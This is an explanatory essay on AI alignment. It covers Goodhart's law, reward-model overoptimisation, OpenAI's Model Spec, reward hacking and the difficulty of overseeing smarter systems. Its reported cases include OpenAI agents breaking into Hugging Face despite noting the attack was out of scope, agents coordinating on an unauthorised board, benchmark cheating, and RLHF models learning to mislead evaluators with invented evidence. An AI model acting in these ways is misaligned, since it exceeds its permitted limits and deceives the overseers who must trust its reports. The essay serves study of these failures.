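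Direct alignment can make matters worse. Suppose a lender earns £100 from a borrower who pays on time and £400 from one who falls behind, pays fees for a year and then clears the debt. The lender might train a model to find people who will struggle in this way. If the model does so reliably and on purpose, it is aligned under Christiano's definition, which is about what the operator wants, but it would do more harm than a model that had not learned the lender's aim.

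### Understanding a goal and pursuing it

Even if the builders have settled on a decent goal, the system may not pursue it. Older warnings about alignment often imagined a machine that would take its builders' words too literally, as in the story of King Midas. Such a machine might not understand what people mean, or it might understand and do something else anyway. Language models have greatly reduced the problem of misunderstanding, but researchers disagree about how much that helps with systems that understand and still do something else.

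Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes how much expectations have changed. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing millions of games against itself, and nobody knew how to teach human values to a system like that. In 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether it would ever be possible. But a language model learns first from human writing, so it picks up how people use words like "fair" and "helpful" before anyone trains it for a job. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, says such a model "understands human values fairly innately now". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the stronger claim that models also inherit humanlike motivations from this text.

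There is good evidence that trained systems can understand what their builders intend, but it doesn't establish that they will act on that understanding. OpenAI found in 2022 that people preferred answers from InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback, to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The larger model had presumably learned more about what people mean, but nobody had trained it to act on that knowledge. The result is also encouraging, because fairly modest training made a small model much more useful.

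The Qwen loan experiment shows how training can separate knowing the intended goal from pursuing it. Qwen wrote sensibly about repayment, so it had some grasp of the task, but it still decided by nationality. But the researchers had rewarded the wrong rule in every example, so we can't tell from the experiment how a model would behave if the reward were only slightly wrong.

In a more troubling case in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. According to an essay in Social Europe, one agent wrote in its reasoning that "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope." It added that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it, and concluded that they should continue. Written reasoning can mislead, as Qwen's did, but an agent that writes down a limit almost certainly knows about it. The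 essay blames reinforcement learning that pushes too hard on imperfect measures such as completed tasks. It compares the models to cars with powerful engines and faulty steering, and argues that there is no compelling evidence that they would escape human control if developers trained and monitored them better.

Understanding the intended goal may still make it easier to learn. In Case C, where two rules fitted the data equally well, the result depended on which one the training method favoured. A model that already has a concept of creditworthiness might need only a little training to use it. But the model also has concepts of nationality and of what an examiner is likely to reward, and training could lead it to use those just as easily.

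Some researchers fear that training produces strange drives that happen to earn high rewards. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that such drives would be catastrophic in a much more powerful system. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, takes the concern seriously but thinks the argument sets too high a standard for safety. If developers wanted a system to reshape the world according to its own long-term goals, even a small flaw in those goals could be disastrous. If they want a system that follows instructions safely, it mainly has to turn down chances to misbehave, and it could do so for reasons no human would share. Similarly, image classifiers can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes that people wouldn't.

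Carlsmith concedes that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations. A system might also obey every prohibition it has learned and still find a harmful route that none of them covers. He is more confident about systems of intermediate ability, but thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, made a similar distinction when he told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards with each new model, but are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't yet really superhuman.

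### Writing the intention down

If a model understands ordinary language, its builders can describe what they want in plain words and train it towards that description. OpenAI does this with its Model Spec, a public account of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on October 29, 2026. OpenAI organised that version around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

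Faithfulness is the foundation, but OpenAI doesn't mean literal obedience by it. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of someone asking for help comparing job offers. The model may take into account that this person once mentioned wanting predictable hours, as long as it states this assumption so that the person can correct it.

OpenAI also sees a danger in too much interpretation. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can suggest that they might regret it, but shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. In Gabriel's terms, OpenAI wants the model to act on expressed intentions and to offer its guess about informed preferences only as advice. A loan model built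 this way could warn the bank that its cutoff excludes many good borrowers, but it would still apply the cutoff.

When people's intentions conflict, the Model Spec ranks OpenAI's firmest rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe a developer who sets up a bot to answer only with a single haiku. When a user asks it for three romantic haiku to choose from, the correct response is one haiku.

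Under this ranking, people outside the conversation depend on the rules about harm for protection. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and not one it wants its models to pursue independently. Pursuing it independently would require judging which of the users' lawful aims were good for society, so the model should help write a business plan for a tobacco company without asking for an ethical justification. This is close to direct alignment with some social limits, and better obedience to those limits would not satisfy a critic who objects to the company's choice of them.

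OpenAI also argues that a model couldn't work everything out from the instruction "be helpful and safe", however clever it was. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but it doesn't settle how to trade one value against another. A more capable model might estimate more accurately the applicant's 80% chance of repaying, but it couldn't calculate whether the bank ought to accept a £40 expected loss to serve such people.

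Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies even more on what a model has learned from human writing. It uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people to read and debate, whereas Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* primarily for Claude. The constitution also explains the reasons for what it asks, which Anthropic describes as central to the current version in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). Mowshowitz sees the Model Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as a description of good character, and he thinks the October revision widened the contrast. He also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

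Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help its models internalise the principles. Training can lag behind the written principles or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation, so a model may still learn something like the salary rule.

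Guo and Wolfe, who work at OpenAI, measured how well its models followed the version of the Model Spec in force in March 2026. They used 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the document. An automated grader, GPT-5 Thinking, scored each answer from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec and a note on what compliance meant in that case. Only answers with a median score of 6 or 7 over five gradings counted as compliant.

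| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is probably real, though some of it may reflect changes to the document after OpenAI trained the older models. GPT-5 Thinking got the best score while grading itself, which is a reason for caution about its lead. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because they didn't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. The test also used simple, everyday requests and left out tasks in which a model acts on its own. It therefore couldn't measure whether a model will respect a limit it understands when that limit keeps it from finishing a task, which is where the Hugging Face agents failed.

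## Why stronger optimisation widens the gap

Everyday requests of the kind OpenAI used to test its models put little pressure on any particular score, but training and long tasks with a target at the end put more. That pressure can break the link between a score and what it is supposed to measure. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The better-known wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, dates from the 1990s.

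### Four ways a measure fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes someone who wants to achieve a goal but can see only a measure of it, and who accepts whatever scores above a cutoff. Raising the cutoff means optimising harder. The paper identifies four mechanisms that can then make the measure diverge from the goal, and several often operate at once.

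Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a score is true quality plus random error, the highest scorers are partly good and partly lucky, so a bank that lends only to the top scorers will find them less reliable than their scores suggest.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which the measure worked. Several well-managed credit cards may be a good sign in a loan application, but an applicant with forty may be using each card to pay off the previous one.

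Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes the measure, or something connected to it, instead of just selecting by it. Applicants with savings accounts may repay more often because they are careful with money, but opening an account for every applicant won't make any of them more careful.

Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with its own aims. Brokers who earn a commission on every approval can learn which traits lead the bank's model to approve an applicant and coach weak applicants to show them.

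Noise by itself doesn't usually make harder selection harmful. Suppose that true creditworthiness G and the error Z both follow normal distributions with mean zero. An applicant with score s then has an expected creditworthiness of

$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

which is the thin-file formula from the mortgage study in another form. If the two variances are equal, a score of 2 indicates a creditworthiness of 1, and a score of 4 indicates 2. The gap between score and truth has doubled, but the bank still does better with the higher scorer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) accordingly treats this as the easiest form to beat, because a correction like the one above deals with it. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, since the behaviour changes sharply as the pressure increases.

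Rare but very large errors can instead make a stricter cutoff select worse applicants. Say creditworthiness follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores are exactly right except for one file in 1,000, where a clerical mistake adds 10. If the bank accepts everyone who scores above 2, their average creditworthiness is about 2.3. If it accepts only those above 5, almost all of them have scores inflated by a clerical mistake, because fewer than one applicant in a million really is that good. Their average creditworthiness is about 0, the same as if the bank had picked applicants at random.

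El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of stronger optimisation depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm.

### Measuring the turning point

To test whether this happens with language models, researchers need to know the true reward, and asking people to judge enough answers is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons of pairs of answers. Then they optimised a language model against one of the small reward models and used the large one to check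 whether the answers had really improved.

In one method, best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. A larger n means harder optimisation. Gao and colleagues measured the amount by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the original answers and the selected ones. This is the same distance that appears in the reinforcement-learning objective for language models. For best-of-n selection, with ln for the natural logarithm, it is

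$$d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

The true reward followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(a - bd)$$

where a determines how fast the answers improve at first and b how fast the improvement wears off. The curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, it looks like this:

| d | True reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

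Zero is the average reward of the original model, so beyond d = 10 the selected answers are worse than ones picked at random.

Best-of-n selection reaches large values of d very slowly. Reaching the peak in this invented example would take about 200 billion answers, while Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000, a d of about 3.2. With a less robust reward model, the true reward peaks much earlier. If b were 0.2, it would peak at 1.25 with d = 2.5, which takes only about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the rest.

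Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by the formula d(a − b ln d). This method moved the model much further for the same improvement, so a given d doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods. A penalty on KL divergence, which developers use to prevent reward hacking, had no more effect here than stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

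Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length has stopped helping. Larger reward models, which had a smaller b, held up better, as did those trained on more comparisons. The researchers didn't expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model, and they cautioned against extrapolating to models that are.

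Their large reward model was also right by definition. A real developer has two further problems. Faulty labels limit what any amount of training can achieve, as the officers' decisions did in Case A, and a model can mislead human judges.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit, but they overoptimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for true quality and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

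Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of preference comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that the average gain over the original model is at most

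$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the prompt. The second limit exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about any others. Even a perfect learner can do no better than pick the best relevant answer it has information about, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If every answer were relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the ceiling from 3.8σ to only 5.2σ.

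In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the judge, and much smaller ones were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each smaller model, the researchers found the n that gave the highest true reward. With the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on ln M accounted for 99.0%, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two logarithmic rules, although tests with larger reward models favoured the square root. The pattern persisted when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

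The peak in the earlier curves therefore moves with the amount of data, and a developer who collects more comparisons can safely optimise harder. The safe limit rises slowly, though, since ten times as much data justifies raising K by only about 2.3. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule on human preferences, or on models that learn from the reward instead of having their answers selected by it.

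### Goals with something missing

A score can accurately measure what it covers and still make a system behave badly because it leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with several attributes people care about, only some of which appear in the machine's objective. The paper assumes that people always prefer more of each attribute, that limited resources force trade-offs, and that the machine keeps improving its objective as far as the world allows.

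The paper's example is a system that recommends posts and articles. People care about the sum of four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Well-being is hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective. The starting values below are invented.

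| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | What people get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the machine moves resources from plentiful attributes to scarce ones, and people benefit. It then continues past the best balance, because the objective contains nothing that would make it stop.

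The loss in this example is modest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which it can be arbitrarily large. One condition is that, for any level of utility, however low, all the possible worlds at least that good lie within finite bounds, so that pushing any attribute far enough makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. Some omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. A machine that fully optimises an incomplete objective will then end up at or below that level of utility. Without the finite bounds, there is no such guarantee. One common way to meet the first condition is for each attribute to matter less and less as it increases. On these assumptions, a bank that scores its system only on profit would eventually lose any amount of fairness in exchange for slightly more profit.

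The theorem applies to a machine that optimises without limit while nobody intervenes, but real training runs end. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the result. First, if the machine can hold every omitted attribute constant, gains on a suitable objective are real gains, though this is hard to arrange for attributes nobody has listed. Second, people can keep replacing the objective with one that covers whatever matters most at the time. This works if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene. Wiener likewise worried about machines that act too fast for people to correct.

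Adding something to the objective can be just as harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an objective that gives a small reward for a step on the way to the real goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points, but the system must then wait 1,000 steps before it can earn more, so it averages about 0.1 points per step. If it also earns 5 points for every step it spends at the halfway stage, it scores highest by staying there forever. Similarly, a loan system that earns a small daily reward for gathering documents might never reach a decision.

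### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Reward hacking is hard to define. If optimising a score makes things worse, the score may have been bad from the start, which nobody would call hacking. Under an earlier definition, a proxy was unhackable only if it was equivalent to the true reward apart from its scale, and hardly any real score is.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving such as how people normally drive. A score is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy leads to. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy does.

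In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic, and the true aim is to shorten everyone's commute. Average speed is a sensible proxy because it correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. The optimised cars blocked the motorway's entrance ramps, which human drivers almost never do. Traffic already on the motorway sped up, raising the average, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. This is reward hacking under the new definition.

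The definition suggests a remedy, which is to penalise a system for getting into situations that the base policy rarely reached. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the change by a quantity called χ² divergence, which grows quickly when a system does things that used to be very unlikely. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward, they prove that

$$\text{true gain} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

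with both gains in standard deviations. Take a correlation of 0.8. If the system gains 1 on the proxy with a χ² of 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If it gains 1.5 with a χ² of 9, the bound is (1.5 − 1.8)/0.8, or about −0.4, and the true reward may have fallen even though the proxy rose by more.

They tested this in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

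| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes in a toy world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

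In every case, optimising the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, and adding the penalty did better. But in the pandemic simulation, the penalty achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the most true reward. A builder who can't see the true reward would have to guess that strength. They left one cell empty because the large reward model that supplied the chatbot's "true" reward could itself be hacked under enough optimisation.

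Applying the penalty to situations as well as actions matters because small changes in action can add up. In the insulin simulation, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A system that gave slightly less insulin at each step chose almost the same individual actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Chatbot developers usually penalise changes in the distribution of responses. That is enough for single answers, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect it to become less adequate for agents that act over many steps.

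### Testing on requirements the system hasn't seen

A penalty limits how far a system can exploit a flawed score but doesn't reveal the flaw. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes looking for flaws by holding out some of the scoring rules as well as some of the examples. An ordinary held-out test holds out only examples and scores them by the same rules used in training, so it missed the postcode rule in Case A.

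Their framework is called Aligned-PAC, after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of how well a system trained on a sample will do on new examples. It replaces the single training objective with many partial requirements, each with its own measure of error, its own kind of example and a threshold for acceptable error. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to drive much as people do on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in rare emergencies. With a single average score, a small improvement on thousands of ordinary roads can outweigh a disastrous response to a hazard. Under Aligned-PAC, a system gets no extra credit for beating a threshold, so it can't make up for failing one requirement by excelling at another.

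Training uses some of the requirements, and the test draws new ones at random from the same source. A requirement's score is zero if the system's average error is within the threshold, and otherwise the square of the excess. The misalignment gap is the average score over all the requirements in the source minus the average over the ones used in training. Suppose a bank's model meets every training requirement but exceeds the threshold by 0.3 on a quarter of all the requirements, such as those about treating districts equally. The gap is then 0.25 × 0.09, or about 0.02.

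Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's first theorem says how much testing is enough to estimate the gap to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more. The tester draws N new requirements, where

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2} \right\rceil$$

and tries the system on 1/ε examples of each, rounded up. The tester then does the same for N random picks from the training requirements. For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, that means 3,506 new requirements with 10 examples each. With the same number of examples for the training requirements, the total is 70,120.

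An error of 0.1 is fairly large on this scale because the scores are squares. A model that exceeded every new threshold by 0.3 would have a gap of at most 0.09, and the test could measure that gap as zero. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples. A second method needs far fewer examples than the first when the error is small, but the number of requirements still grows with the inverse square of the error.

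A bank that only wants a pass or a fail can use a smaller test, which takes 2,100 examples. It draws 60 new requirements, tries the model on 35 examples of each, and accepts it only if the average error is within the threshold for every requirement. A model that exceeds more than 10% of all thresholds by more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of passing. However, a good model that only just meets its thresholds may fail by bad luck.

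These guarantees hold however capable the model is, which is unusual and valuable, but they depend on where the requirements come from. If nobody includes a requirement about districts, the test can't detect the postcode rule, and adding thousands of near-duplicate requirements helps little. Developers also have to settle on the model before testing it. If they use the results to improve it, they need new requirements for the next test. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could write requirements, but they point out that it might share the blind spots of the model it is testing.

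The paper leaves open how many requirements a system has to train on before it will meet others it hasn't seen. It offers a training method that keeps giving more weight to whichever requirements the system is failing. Under fairly strong assumptions, including that some model can comfortably meet almost all the requirements, the method produces a set of models that together satisfy the training requirements, but it doesn't guarantee that they will satisfy new ones.

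### Cheating by frontier systems

The most capable current systems sometimes exploit the way people score them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was longer when it counted runs with cheating as successes than when it counted them as failures, and it did not consider the figures robust. Such reward hacking makes it harder to find out what a model can do, as well as what goals it is pursuing.

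The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, during one of OpenAI's security tests, was much more serious. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to July 11–13. On July 20, OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them. An independent investigation published by METR in August found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

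To METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This is close to adversarial Goodhart, which Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to attempt. METR had to infer the motive from what the agents did and wrote, but the attack went far beyond a model picking up a harmless quirk of its reward.

Neither case shows that cheating increases with capability, because neither compares stronger and weaker systems under the same pressure. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a reason to expect that it does. A more capable model can find subtler gaps in a test. For example, it might speed up a program in a sophisticated way that passes every check but fails on an input nobody tried. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

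### Capability also helps

True reward can rise even as the gap widens. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.1, suppose the small reward model's score rises linearly with d, which is roughly what Gao and colleagues saw. Between d = 2 and d = 5, the gap between that score and the true reward grows from 0.4 to 2.5, but the true reward also rises, from 1.6 to 2.5. A developer who stopped at d = 2 because the gap was growing would miss more than a third of the achievable true reward.

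The same study provides the most direct evidence against a simple link between capability and overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues optimised two language models, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same reward model. The true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the shortfall was almost the same, although the researchers had expected the larger model to overoptimise sooner. The larger model gained less from the optimisation, but it started from a higher level and did better overall. The later study of direct training methods found that smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length. Two model sizes from 2022 are thin evidence about current systems, but they suggest that overoptimisation depends on how hard training pushes on the score, and that a larger model doesn't automatically push harder.

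Capability can also improve the score itself. Larger reward models were harder to overoptimise, and OpenAI's newer models comply with its Model Spec more often than GPT-4o did. A sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so when the task is to prove precisely stated theorems, a more capable system that earns more reward has proved more of them. A bank has no such checker for its loans, and in Case A a more powerful model would only copy the officers' prejudice more accurately.

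## Why the problem is harder when the system is smarter than its overseers

A bank can check its loan model by waiting to see who repays. This takes years and leaves out everyone the bank refused, but the bank can recognise a default without understanding the model.

Now suppose a government asks a far more capable system to reorganise a whole credit market. The system merges some lenders, closes others, rewrites the terms of every mortgage and supplies thousands of pages of reasons that no auditor can follow. Waiting to see the results won't settle whether this was what the government wanted. There is only one credit market, so nobody can compare it with the same market left alone. Any harm might take twenty years to appear, and in the meantime the system would be deciding which records lenders keep. So the auditors would have to judge the plan itself, which they can't do.

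Researchers who expect alignment to get harder as systems improve rely on some version of the argument below. The right-hand column summarizes the current evidence for each premise.

| Premise | Standing |
|---|---|
| Training rewards what overseers judge to be good | Established, except where a program or a real outcome does the judging |
| Overseers judge reliably only what they are competent to judge | Established for people working alone; disputed how far help can stretch their competence |
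| Where seeming good and being good differ, training rewards seeming good | Established when the judge lacks the facts; disputed how often that happens in ordinary training |
| A more capable system finds more of these differences | Plausible, with little direct evidence |
| Overseers can't correct errors they can't see | Established for direct correction; disputed for indirect methods |
| A system that understands it is under test may behave well for that reason | Sound as logic; disputed how much it matters in practice |
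| Some failures may not allow a second attempt | Plausible, and the most disputed |

If all seven hold, a system smarter than its overseers could have the wrong goal and keep it through training, testing and correction.

### What overseers can judge

Training on human feedback rewards what people approve of, because the reward comes from their preferences or from a model of them. Some systems can be trained without human approval. A system can learn Go from wins and losses without a judge who understands its moves, and a program can check a formal proof. But many important tasks, such as reorganising a credit market, have no clear right answer to check against. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, calls these hard fuzzy tasks. He reports that his team at Anthropic spent much of its oversight research in 2025 on them, but made little progress and doesn't really know why.

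In a 2021 essay, Ajeya Cotra compared people overseeing a superhuman system to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can interview and test candidates, but can't tell one who would look after the company from one who says whatever children like to hear or one who plans to take the money.

Today's overseers are better placed than the child. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) says that when people can read a record of what a model did and see whether anything was wrong, they can keep fixing faults until they disappear. They can't do this once the work is too complex to follow or the faults are too subtle to catch. Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, didn't think developers had reached that point in November 2025. People needed another model's help to read some of the records, but only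 because the models were doing so much. The break-in at Hugging Face the following July was similar, since the investigators had a huge number of messages to read but could understand them.

### Is checking easier than doing?

People can often check work they couldn't have done themselves. Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks people care about, including alignment research, and gave this as a reason for optimism.

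Some tasks are easier to check than to do. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 is right. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. An engineer who claims that a banking program has a security hole can prove it by breaking in. But to check a claim that the program has no holes, someone has to rule out every possible way in, which may take longer than writing the program did. An answer is easy to check when it comes with short, decisive evidence, and there is seldom such evidence that nothing will go wrong.

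Some claims in the credit market plan are easier to check than others. An auditor could confirm that the budget adds up, but to confirm that no group of borrowers would be worse off in twenty years, they would have to work out everything the plan might do to those borrowers. The same is true of claims in alignment research. Leike lists several areas in which researchers can measure progress, such as using one model to catch another's misbehaviour. But the claim that a system will not deceive us in situations we haven't tried is hard to confirm, as is the claim that a program has no security holes.

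Overseers can use other AI models to help them check a system. Leike's team already gives one model a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model under test could avoid only by harming people, and asks it to draw out misbehaviour. A second model then judges what the tested model did. But the checkers may all miss the same faults. Suppose one AI checker misses 10% of serious faults. Three checkers with independent blind spots would all miss only 0.1%. If half of each checker's misses are faults that all three miss, because they are versions of the same model, together they still miss about 5%. A reader commenting on Leike's essay made this point about science in general, which corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes. A field that hands its research to one family of models would lose some of that protection. Researchers have begun to test more elaborate methods,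 including debates between models, but shared blind spots would weaken any method that relies on similar checkers.

### When a good argument beats a right answer

Suppose a model answers questions that its judge finds hard. If it answers plainly, it is right half the time. The judge approves 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so 60% of its answers are approved. If the model learns to argue more persuasively, it is right only 40% of the time, but the judge still approves 90% of its right answers and now approves 70% of its wrong ones, so its approval rate rises to 78%. Training on approval will favour the persuasive version. It would favour the plain version if the judge approved fewer than 40% of the persuasive version's wrong answers.

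Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in people. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. They had one small language model answer questions about long passages of text by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and had a second model write programs to solve coding problems. They then trained both models using stand-ins for human judgement. For the questions, the reward came from a model trained either on people's verdicts about this task or on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, it came from passing the two simplest tests, because human evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests they wrote themselves.

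Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each piece of code. They didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training, and they earned more for judging correctly.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | All judgements in error, before | All judgements in error, after |
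|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The evaluators approved more of the work after training, but hardly any more of it was correct. The question-answering model had become better at inventing evidence, including statistics, and at keeping its arguments consistent. The programs had become harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's, but the evaluator found the fault quickly only in the earlier version's. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they weren't making less effort.

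Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. Since neither model could tell which answer was right, training could improve little besides a persuasive tone.

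Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two question-answering experiments with the full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They then cut the passages again but kept their other changes. The model learned little, but they didn't see the original pattern of accuracy falling while the reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

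*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique, includes a reply in which Wen's team says it withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. The original paper had not mentioned this. The critics also found some shortened text in the programming experiment, but said they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the result.

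The question-answering results are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary training teaches a model to mislead people, but they do illustrate the premise about judges who lack the facts. Training improved the arguments but not the answers when the judge could not read the passage, and it improved the answers when both models could read it.

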